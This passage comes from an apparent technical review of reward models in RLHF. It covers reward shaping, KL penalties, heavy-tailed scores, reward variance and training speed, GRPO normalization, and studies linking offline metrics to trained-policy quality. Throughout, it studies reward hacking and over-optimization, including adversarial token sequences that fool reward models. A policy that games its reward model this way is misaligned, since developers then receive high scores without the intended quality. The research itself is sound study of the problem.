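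In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared more transformations on a policy with 2 billion parameters. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. The table shows the trained policy's length-adjusted win rate against the initial policy on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, where 50% means no improvement.

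| Scores used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.1% |
| Standardized | 0.03% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid after centring | 47.6% |
| Min–max scaled | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid after centring | 70.8% |

The penalty coefficient was only 0.005 throughout, so the differences in the table partly reflect how much each transformation weakens the optimization. Min–max scaling is linear and, apart from drift in its running minimum and maximum, acts like a larger penalty coefficient, yet it accounts for most of the improvement over the original scores. Raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 in a separate run on the original scores also improved the win rate. A fair comparison of the transformations' shapes has to test each one at a range of coefficients, as Wang and colleagues did.

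Fu and colleagues argue that very large scores also make the critic hard to train, so part of the sigmoid's benefit is separate from its effect on the optimum. Consistent with this, the sigmoid helped less under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic and instead compares each response with others to the same prompt.

GRPO also standardizes the scores on each prompt. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) proves that, with many responses per prompt and without the usual limit on update size, the next policy is the reference policy reweighted by exp(a/β), where a is the score in standard deviations above the current policy's mean. Doubling all scores then has no effect. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation σ has the same effect as changing the penalty from β to βσ. As a policy concentrates on one answer, σ shrinks and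 the penalty weakens. Standardizing doesn't fix model B, because its bad responses still have the wider spread.

Capping the scores can keep the share of good responses from falling to zero, though a developer needs labelled responses to find the right cap. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the reward is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, the best policy approaches rejection sampling at that threshold as β goes to zero. Capped scores have the same limit, because all responses above the cap tie. If a developer caps model B's scores at 1.43, the share of good responses rises steadily towards 40% as the penalty weakens.

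### Errors among the highest scores

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, examine which errors do the most harm at a given KL divergence. They treat the score as a function of true reward and assume that both run evenly from 0 to 1 over the initial policy's responses. The reward model can then put responses in the wrong order but can't alter the overall distribution of scores. Under these assumptions the KL divergence of the best policy depends only on β, whatever errors the reward model makes. The errors affect only the win rate, which is the chance that a response from the trained policy is better than one from the initial policy:

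win rate = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · exp(u/β) du / (β(exp(1/β) − 1)).

Here Q(u) is the true reward at score quantile u, as in the best-of-n formula, and exp(u/β) replaces uⁿ⁻¹. At β = 0.1, the top tenth of the scores receives 63% of the weight.

Two faulty reward models illustrate the theorem. One ranks the worse half of the responses in exactly the reverse order and the better half correctly. The other does the opposite. Each misorders a pair only when both responses come from the reversed half, so both have a pairwise accuracy of 75%. The theorem gives these win rates:

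| β | KL divergence | No errors | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 77% | 75% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 98% | 98% | 52% |

*Chasing the Tail* reports the same pattern for other proportions. Ranking just the top 10% correctly was enough for the win rate to approach the optimum at moderate KL divergence. With the top 40% ranked correctly, the win rate was close to optimal even with the worst arrangement of the rest.

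The weight exp(u/β) depends on the score, not on the true reward. Reversing the order of only the best 10% of responses would still leave a win rate of at least 90% in the limit, because the top-scoring responses would still be better than 90% of all responses. Giving a terrible response a top score does far more harm than misordering two excellent ones. The theorem also assumes that equally good responses get equal scores, so it doesn't cover faults like model B's, which come from the spread of scores among equally good responses.

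A policy rarely produces excellent responses, which makes this part of the range hard to learn. Responses from stronger models are easier to obtain, but a reward model trained on them may learn their style instead of their quality. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used rubrics to avoid this. A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, and a response's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets, as judged by a language model. GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric from the prompt alone, then compared two responses and added criteria that distinguished them. The "good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse pairs from several strong models.

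The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the resulting scores with GRPO. The first two columns of figures show how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of strong responses and on pairs of weak ones. The last three show the trained policy's win rate against Qwen3-8B on general, health and finance prompts. All figures are percentages.

| Rubric | Accuracy, strong pairs | Accuracy, weak pairs | General | Health | Finance |
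|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 40.3 | 66.2 | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 |
| One good pair | 42.2 | 67.9 | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 |
| One great pair | 45.8 | 66.7 | 36.8 | 26.5 | 42.2 |
| Four great pairs | 49.2 | 68.9 | 38.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 47.9 | 69.8 | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 |

Accuracy on strong pairs is below 50% because ties count as errors. In the second and third rows, moving from a good pair to a great one lowered accuracy on weak pairs by 1.2 points and raised it on strong pairs by 3.6, and the policy improved in all three domains. In the last two rows, the policy still improved even though accuracy on strong pairs fell slightly. In longer runs, the rubrics with no refinement or one pair led to an early peak and then a rapid decline, while the rubrics from four diverse pairs delayed the decline until late in training.

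GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the policies, so shared preferences may inflate the win rates. HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by experts, gives some independent support. The policy scored 0.300 there with the first rubric, 0.316 with one great pair and 0.351 with four diverse pairs.

### Heavy tails defeat the penalty

The formula for the best policy requires E[exp(r/β)] to be finite. If the scores have a heavy upper tail, one that falls more slowly than any exponential, this average is infinite for every β and no best policy exists. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies then reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, and call this catastrophic Goodhart.

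The construction moves a little probability to extremely high scores. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, so responses scoring above t have an average score of 1.5t. Raising the share of responses above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds 15 points to the average score at a KL divergence of 0.15. Raising the share above one million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ also adds 15 points, at a KL divergence of only 0.0003. In the second case, 99.999% of responses still follow the old distribution, so if true reward lies between 0 and 1, its average can hardly have changed.

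An exponential tail doesn't allow this. If the chance of a score above t is e⁻ᵗ, adding 10 points in the same way produces a KL divergence of about 10, whichever of the two thresholds the policy aims for. Best-of-n is also safer. It makes no response more than n times as likely as before, so raising a probability from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ would take about 10¹³ draws.

Kwa and colleagues' favourable result for selection above a threshold has a counterpart in training. If error and true reward are independent and light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, the true reward of the best policy grows without limit as β goes to zero. In Model B, error and true reward are not independent, so weak penalties ruin the policy even though both are light-tailed. The unfavourable theorem proves that bad policies with high scores exist, but not that training would find them.

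The team tested whether real scores have heavy tails using two reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores on 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B Chat looked roughly normal. So did the Pythia model's scores on sequences of random tokens, while Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Since sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, the team also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would raise its average score by about 0.02 points at a KL divergence of 13.4, roughly the divergence of best-of-n with 1.7 million draws.

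These results are consistent with light tails, but they cover only two older reward models and a limited search. Zhang, Li and colleagues later found more extreme scores with a stronger attack. They trained a policy to produce token sequences that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a 2025 reward model, would score highly. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores became heavier than that of a normal distribution. A separate reward model's score for the decoded text rose and then fell. The set-up was artificial, though, because the reward model received the tokens directly, without the prompt.

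Zhang, Li and colleagues propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence of order α, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. With a fixed limit on this divergence, the best policy multiplies each response's probability by a power of the amount its score exceeds a threshold, instead of by an exponential of the score. For α = 2, the multiplier for a response 10 points above the threshold is 10 times the multiplier for a response 1 point above it. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, it would be e⁹, or about 8,100, times as large. In both the power-transformation test and the token attack, true reward levelled off under the Rényi penalty instead of collapsing. Some of this improvement may come from a stricter penalty, since the team used a coefficient of 1 for both divergences and the Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than the KL divergence.

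Bounding the reward also prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but Kwa and colleagues warn that it can create a new error when the true reward has a heavy tail. Capped rewards, for instance, would give a trading system no incentive to account for very large losses.

### Training and selection on five responses

Over-optimization can still occur when the reward model's errors are bounded. If the difference between score and true reward stays within a range of width M, training can change the average difference by at most M√(KL/2), according to Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). At a KL divergence of 1.1, this limit is 0.74M, which still allows substantial harm. Wahi also gives an example with only five possible responses, so training and best-of-n can be compared exactly.

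| Response | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial probability | 50% | 30% | 16% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| True reward | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Score, first reward model | 0 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Score, second reward model | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The first reward model overrates the two rare responses, d and e, but still orders 94% of random pairs of different responses correctly. The second overrates the most common response, a, and orders 21% of such pairs correctly.

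With the first reward model, both methods help and then harm. The initial policy has an average true reward of 0.309.

| Training, 1/β | 2 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.513 | 0.666 | 0.616 | 0.398 |

| Best-of-n, n | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.624 | 0.680 | 0.626 | 0.354 | 0.183 |

The two peaks are close in height and occur at almost the same KL divergence, about 1.15 for training and 1.11 for best-of-8. As n or 1/β grows further, both methods converge to response e and a true reward of 0.100. With the second reward model, true reward falls from the start under both methods because more optimization only makes the worthless response a more likely. Ordinary pairwise accuracy would have revealed the second model's fault but not the first model's.

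Suppose the first reward model instead scored d at 0.81 and e at 0.82, just above c at 0.80. The order wouldn't change, so neither would any best-of-n result in the table. But training at 1/β = 20 would give a true reward of 0.770 instead of 0.398, because d and e would no longer score far enough above c to make up for their low initial probabilities.

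## How the spread of scores sets the speed of training

In practice, training moves towards the best policy in many small steps and usually stops before reaching it. How far it gets depends partly on how much the reward model's scores vary across the responses the policy tends to produce.

PPO and GRPO belong to a family of algorithms called policy gradient methods, which draw responses from the current policy and make the higher-scoring ones more likely. In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number θ(y) for each response y and gives it a probability proportional to exp(θ(y)). For one prompt and no KL penalty, each step changes θ(y) in proportion to

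π(y) · (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the probability of the response and V is the policy's average score. The first factor is small for a rare response, however high its score. If all the common responses score about the same, the second factor is small for them, so hardly anything moves.

Suppose a softmax policy with one logit for a good response and one for a bad response gives each half the time. If the scores are 1 and 0, policy gradient training changes each logit at a rate of 0.25. If the scores are 0.51 and 0.49, the rate is 0.005. Best-of-n selects the same response in both cases, but training with the closer scores takes 50 times as many steps to reach any given share of good responses. The reward variance, or the variance of the scores over the policy's responses to the prompt, is 0.25 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second.

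*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proved that, for language models, the expected gradient from a prompt goes to zero as the standard deviation of the scores on that prompt goes to zero. The same holds for PPO. The Adam optimizer does not solve the problem because it rescales the combined gradient of a batch, so prompts with a small spread still contribute little compared with the others.

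### What the theorems assume and prove

Razin and colleagues turned the vanishing gradient into bounds on training time. They assume that scores lie between −1 and 1 and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates it from sampled responses. Their first theorem covers any policy that generates tokens one at a time with the usual softmax function. For the average true reward on a prompt to rise by a chosen amount, training needs at least

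t ≥ C · (average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the average runs over the training prompts and the variance is that of the initial policy. A thousandfold cut in variance raises this minimum tenfold. The constant C depends on the chosen gain, the KL penalty, the maximum response length L and how strongly the network's outputs react to changes in its parameters.

The theorem gives only a minimum training time, so high variance does not guarantee fast training. It also can't predict how long a run will take, because C contains the factor 1/(8L²), which is about one two-millionth for responses of up to 512 tokens.

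The other two theorems use the simplified policy with one number per response. In both, the minimum time scales as the variance to the power −1/2. This is consistent with the example above, where reducing the variance by a factor of 2,500 made training 50 times slower.

The second theorem compares two reward models whose accuracies can take almost any values. In the extreme case, the first model ranks every response correctly but squeezes all its scores between 0 and 1/T, so the minimum training time grows in proportion to T. The second model gives one excellent response, y, a score of 1 and puts nearly all other pairs in the wrong order. If the KL penalty is weak enough, training with the second model takes time at most proportional to 1/π(y), where π(y) is the probability of y. This bound can still be enormous, because a 100-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 50% has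 a total probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

A developer could undo the squeezing by multiplying all scores by T. But the proof also allows a reward model that already uses the full range and gives high scores only to responses the policy almost never produces, and multiplication can't help in that case. Multiplying the scores also magnifies the noise in gradient estimates, and it did not change the trends in preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues.

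The third theorem shows that no single ranking of reward models can be right for every starting policy. Suppose one reward model gives a score of 1 to an excellent response, a, and −1 to everything else, and another does the same for a different excellent response, b. If a policy produces a 30% of the time and b once in a million, the first model has a reward variance of 0.84 and the second 0.000004. Training is quick with the first and arbitrarily slow with the second. The reverse is true for a policy that favours b, even if both policies start with the same average true reward.

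### An experiment with a compressed reward model

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a policy, Pythia-2.8B, which they first fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers. ArmoRM's score served as the true reward. They used it to relabel 33,135 UltraFeedback comparisons and trained five reward models on them, replacing between 0% and 100% of the response pairs with pairs drawn from the policy. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This kept the ranking of responses to each prompt but removed most of the spread in scores on the scaled prompts.

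They then trained the policy on another 8,284 prompts with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. They drew two responses per prompt.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
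| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Before training, the team divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. This makes the total variance 1, so a within-prompt variance of 0.630 means that 63% of the variation lies between responses to the same prompt and the rest between prompts. A reward model whose average score differs widely between prompts gets a low value even if it separates the responses to each prompt well.

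Other rewards can have even lower shares. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports 15.7% on medical prompts and 17.6% on science prompts for scores that add up rubric points, with eight responses per prompt. The medical figure rises from 9.2% with two responses to 17.3% with 32. This rise almost exactly matches the bias from dividing by n instead of n − 1 when computing a variance, so shares from different group sizes need a correction before they can be compared.

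After one epoch, which covered half of the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance and −0.507 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. The best predictor was the average of the variance and the mean of the two accuracies, with a correlation of 0.940. In the first two epochs, training on one of the less accurate reward models raised the true reward faster than training on ArmoRM directly. In longer runs, the gain from such models levelled off sooner and could reverse. Policies trained on accurate reward models reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence from the initial policy.

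### What the correlations rest on

Each correlation comes from six reward models. A correlation of 0.834 from six points has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.98 by the standard approximation. Razin and colleagues also ran four variations with the smaller Pythia-1B, and the link to true reward was weaker in all of them.

| Set-up | Variance and score gain | Variance and true gain | On-policy accuracy and true gain | Off-policy accuracy and true gain | Combined measure and true gain |
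|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.982 | 0.834 | −0.283 | −0.507 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.941 | 0.409 | 0.290 | −0.070 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.662 | 0.259 | 0.050 | −0.507 | 0.286 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.887 | 0.391 | 0.264 | −0.176 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, different score scaling | 0.936 | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.033 | 0.808 |

The compressed model strongly affects these numbers. Among the five trained reward models in the main experiment, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rise together, with a correlation of 0.999, so comparing those five cannot show which one matters. Only the compressed model, which has the highest accuracy and the lowest variance, makes it possible to distinguish their effects.

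The published rank correlations for Pythia-2.8B are consistent with only one ranking of the six models by gain. The models with 50%, 75%, 100% and 25% on-policy pairs come first, in that order, followed by the compressed model and then the one with no on-policy pairs. This ranking implies that variance and on-policy accuracy each have a rank correlation of 0.6 with the true gain among the five trained models. Adding the compressed model raises the correlation for variance to 0.71 and lowers the correlation for accuracy to 0.20. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy is often negatively correlated with the gain in a set-up that includes the compressed model, but not always in other set-ups.

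The compressed model still shows that accuracy alone is not enough. But the experiment does not show that variance is a better predictor than on-policy accuracy among reward models that developers would ordinarily train.

The high correlations with score gain are also partly due to the scale of the scores. If one reward model's gaps within prompts are twice as large as another's, the same change in the policy produces twice the score gain. The last row of the table supports this explanation. For that row, the team scaled the scores so that every reward model had the same average variance within prompts, and the first theorem's bound no longer favours any of them. The original variances still correlated at 0.936 with score gain, but only at 0.279 with true gain.

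### Public reward models

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained six policies with each of four public reward models, using RLOO for one pass over the prompts. The table gives the gain in true reward.

| Initial policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Gemma-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.108 | 0.173 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.131 |
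| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.274 | 0.320 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 | 0.248 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.101 | 0.097 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.094 | 0.091 |

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance and the largest score gain with all six policies, but by true reward it was never the best and was the worst with four policies. Its on-policy accuracy was between 64% and 68%, while that of the other three models ranged from 70% to 76%. When the policy was Pythia-1B, the reward model with the lowest variance, GRM-Gemma-2-2B, gave the highest average gain.

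The best reward model changed with the policy, as the third theorem allows. GRM-Gemma-2-2B beat GRM-Llama-3.2-3B on Pythia-1B and lost to it on Pythia-2.8B, by margins well above the variation between runs. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly the best for the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and among the worst for the instruction-tuned version of the same model, but all four gains in the last row are within the noise.

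### The part of the variance that separates good from bad

RM-Gemma-2B's results make sense once the variance is divided between the two classes of response. Let p be the share of the policy's responses that are good. (Earlier sections called this share π, which here stands for the policy.) By the standard rule for the variance of a mixture,

reward variance = p(1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋)² + pσ₊² + (1 − p)σ₋².

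Only the first term comes from a difference between good and bad responses, while the other two measure spread within each class. Some of that spread may reflect real differences in quality that a good-or-bad label doesn't record, but it may also come from noise or from the reward model scoring long answers higher.

For the three example models, which all have a pairwise accuracy of 76%, the terms are as follows.

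| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance, 50% good | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Part that separates good from bad | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reward variance, 20% good | 1.16 | 1.38 | 0.94 |
| Part that separates good from bad | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

When half of the responses are good, neither accuracy nor reward variance distinguishes the models. When 20% are good, model B has the highest reward variance and model C the lowest, the reverse of how their trained policies ranked in the previous section. This is because most responses are then bad, and model B spreads the scores of bad responses most widely.

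The formula for the best policy shows why the extra spread doesn't help. As 1/β rises from zero, the average score at first increases at a rate equal to the reward variance. The true reward at first increases at a rate equal to its covariance with the score, which is p(1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋) when responses are either good or bad. With 20% good responses, this is 0.16 for all three models. Model B has the largest variance, so its score rises fastest at first, but its share of good responses rises no faster than the others'.

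*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) derives a similar result for a different method, which trains the policy to imitate its own successful responses. When the measure of success is imperfect, the true improvement at each decision equals the covariance between the possible actions' true and measured advantages, divided by the measured success rate.

When the score is the true reward, variance alone is enough, because the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. *Learning from Failures* (2026) tested this case in a controlled setting, drawing 128 actions per context to measure the variance. The gain over ordinary fine-tuning tracked the variance divided by the strength of the regularization, as the theory predicts.

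The same reasoning explains why variance works well for choosing prompts when a program checks the answers. Every correct response scores 1 and every incorrect one scores 0, so the spread within each class is zero and the total variance is p(1 − p). This variance is highest when the policy solves a prompt half the time. *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (2026) targets that success rate when it intervenes on rollouts, the responses that a policy samples during training. *MMR1* (2025) selects prompts by variance and proves that the expected improvement from a training step has a lower bound proportional to that variance. With a learned reward model, though, the same rule could select the prompts with the noisiest scores.

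*ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to the rewards, citing the theorems of Razin and colleagues as a reason to raise the variance, and reports faster convergence. The theorems don't support this step, because they concern the variance of a fixed score across different responses. Fresh zero-mean noise leaves each response's expected score and the exact gradient unchanged, so any speed-up must come from something else, such as more exploration.

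### What GRPO's rescaling changes

The theorems and the main experiment use scores at their original scale. GRPO instead standardizes the scores within each group of responses to a prompt. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this cancels any multiplier shared by the whole group.

The compressed reward model differs from ArmoRM by such a multiplier, so under GRPO it should train the policy almost exactly as ArmoRM does. This requires the remaining spread to be much larger than rounding error and the small constant that software adds to the denominator. Razin and colleagues did not test this prediction, because they used GRPO only with the public reward models. GRPO removes the effect of the squeezed scores in their second theorem in the same way.

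The third theorem's example still applies under GRPO. A reward model that gives −1 to everything except one response in a million will give the same score to every response in nearly every group. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) notes that a group with identical rewards supplies no useful signal even after normalization. GRPO can enlarge small differences in reward between sampled responses, but it can't create differences where there are none.

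Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores also changes the initial rate at which the true reward rises, which becomes the covariance divided by that standard deviation. With 20% good responses, this rate is 0.149 for model A, 0.136 for model B and 0.165 for model C. A wide spread within classes now slows training instead of having no initial effect, and the rates rank the three models correctly.

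*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that with two responses per group, normalization leaves only the sign of the score difference. The GRPO runs by Razin and colleagues used groups of two, so the size of a score gap could not affect the policy updates unless the gap was zero. RM-Gemma-2B still had the largest score gain with all three policies tested, which fits the explanation that a wide spread inflates score gains. By true reward, GRM-Gemma-2-2B was best for Pythia-1B, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the highest average for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The four reward models were too close to separate on the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B.

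Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO, subtracts the mean score but does not divide by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that this is equivalent to RLOO up to a constant factor in the learning rate. The original form of the variance argument therefore applies to Dr. GRPO.

### When rescaling helps and when it amplifies noise

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a drawback of rescaling, using a model in which each score is a true value plus noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. On a prompt where the true values have a standard deviation of 1, the true values account for 99% of the variance in the scores. On a prompt where they have a standard deviation of 0.01, they account for 1%. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's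 scores, which gives both prompts the same weight. Without this division, the second prompt's mostly random updates would be about ten times smaller than the first's.

The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model and eight responses per prompt. Removing the division raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7% to 52.6%. The win rate on creative writing prompts from Arena-Hard rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly. The division made little difference on mathematics with a correctness check, where the rewards contain no noise.

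*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also found faster improvement and a higher peak without the division when rewards were finely graded. In its example, the division can make a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 look like one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) keeps the division but gives less weight to responses whose scores the reward model marks as uncertain.

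However, *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, 2026) proves that dividing by the spread of each prompt's rewards can speed up convergence, because it adapts the step size to each prompt. On grade-school and competition mathematics, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters did better with the division. The advantage appeared in the middle of training, when the spread of rewards differed most between prompts. At 7 billion parameters, the difference disappeared. On mathematics problems like these, a small spread usually means that the prompt is very easy or very hard, not that the score is noisy.

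When a developer adds several rewards together, GRPO divides the sum by its standard deviation, which leaves the proportions between the rewards unchanged. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that the reward with the highest variance dominates, and rescales each reward separately to prevent this. Removing the division does not solve the problem. In *GDPO* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter policy learned to call software tools with one reward for correctness and another for format. The format was correct in 76% of outputs with standard GRPO, in none without the division, and in 81% when each reward was normalized before they were added.

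A model that trains faster can also exploit the reward model's errors sooner. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared three algorithms on a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters. RLOO reached a high score first and GRPO last, but GRPO was the most resistant to reward hacking, in which a model pursues a high score without the intended quality. RLOO was again the most vulnerable in a model with 8 billion parameters. The paper attributes GRPO's resistance to its normalization, which weakens the effect of extreme scores, although the algorithms also differ in other ways.

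## Which measurements predicted the quality of trained policies

Theory suggests which properties of the score distributions should affect a trained policy. To test this, researchers train one policy against each of several reward models and check which offline measurement ranked the reward models in the same order as the quality of their policies. Each data point requires a full training run, so the studies are small. The main experiment by Razin and colleagues, described in the previous section, had six reward models. The other experiments trained between 7 and 17 policies each.

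### Nine policies and 12,190 human votes

Of these experiments, only the one in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* had people judge the trained policies. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO nine times, each time on the preferences of a different reward model. They chose popular reward models with high RewardBench scores, expecting these to be the hardest to tell apart. The original model generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and a response from a randomly chosen rank became the rejected one. Chatbot Arena users then compared the policies blind for six days in September 2024, and the team converted their 12,190 votes into an Arena score for each policy.

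| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes (%) | Mean accuracy on correctness tasks (%) | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1 | 60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 59.1 | 64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6 | 61 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 56 | 1173 |
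| InternLM2-20B | 61.0 | 63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3 | 61 | 1172 |

The untrained policy scored 1178, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Four of the nine reward models therefore produced no measurable improvement. Among these strong models, the original RewardBench score correlated negatively with the Arena score.

Accuracy predicted the Arena scores best among the measurements on human votes, with a correlation of 0.71 for overall accuracy in the published tables. On the correctness tasks, the correlation is 0.60 for mean accuracy and 0.75 for accuracy on MATH alone. AUC predicted the scores better than the other correctness metrics across the individual tasks. It uses all 32 responses to a prompt, while PPE's accuracy uses five pairs, so lower sampling noise may explain part of its advantage. The highest point and the end point of the best-of-n curve predicted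 the scores less well.

PPE also uses each reward model to rank the 20 language models whose answers appear in the votes. How well these rankings agreed with the human ranking had almost no relation to the Arena score. Skywork-Gemma-2-27B came closest to the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.95, yet it had the lowest accuracy on single votes and did not improve the policy. Errors on single responses can cancel in an average over hundreds of votes, but during training each error can put a bad response on the preferred side of a pair.

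This experiment produced two headline correlations. In the conclusion, the team reports 0.77 for PPE's evaluations in general, without specifying a metric. The team obtained the other, 0.80, by standardizing the accuracies within each of six categories of votes, such as coding or mathematics, and taking a low quantile of each reward model's six values instead of their average. A reward model's weakest categories thus predicted the Arena score better than its average did. The team suggests that this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain. Nemotron-4-340B fits this explanation, since it judged 61.9% of instruction-following votes correctly but only 57.7% of votes between similar responses, and its policy came last.

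The quantile's advantage is small for a sample of nine reward models, though. Accuracy on coding prompts alone gives a correlation of 0.79, so choosing one category after seeing the results works about as well as the quantile. The overall correlation of 0.71 also depends on the two closely related Athene models. Among the other seven reward models, the correlation between accuracy and Arena score is only 0.28.

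This design could not have detected most effects of the score distributions. DPO used only which response in each pair was preferred, so any transformation that kept the order of the scores would have produced the same training data. Reward variance and the sizes of score gaps therefore could not affect the result. With 16 responses per prompt, only about 15% of the preferred responses came from the top 1% of scores. The team warns that PPO, which draws new responses during training, may need a reward model with different properties.

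### Ten reward models that take turns as the true reward

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, replaced human judges with other reward models. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B on the same preference data, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. Every reward model then served in turn as the true reward for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. The team optimized a policy for each reward model in two ways, by best-of-1,280 and by PPO without a KL penalty. It measured success as

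share of the possible gain = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀)),

where J is the average true reward, π₀ the initial policy, π the policy optimized for the imperfect reward model and π* the policy optimized for the true reward with the same settings.

Accuracy on RewardBench's pairs correlated with this share at 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.64 under PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relation weak because reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. The most accurate reward model often did not produce the best policy. The team ranked its policy among the alternatives and averaged one divided by that rank, getting 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO. A value of 1 would mean that the most accurate reward model always produced the best policy, while 0.5 is the value if its policy always ranked second.

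The team also tried other measurements, using five responses per prompt. The table gives their rank correlations with the share of the possible gain.

| Measurement | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy, five responses per prompt | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Correlation between score and true reward | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| True reward gained by best-of-5 | 0.666 | 0.670 |
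| ξ, a newer rank correlation | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

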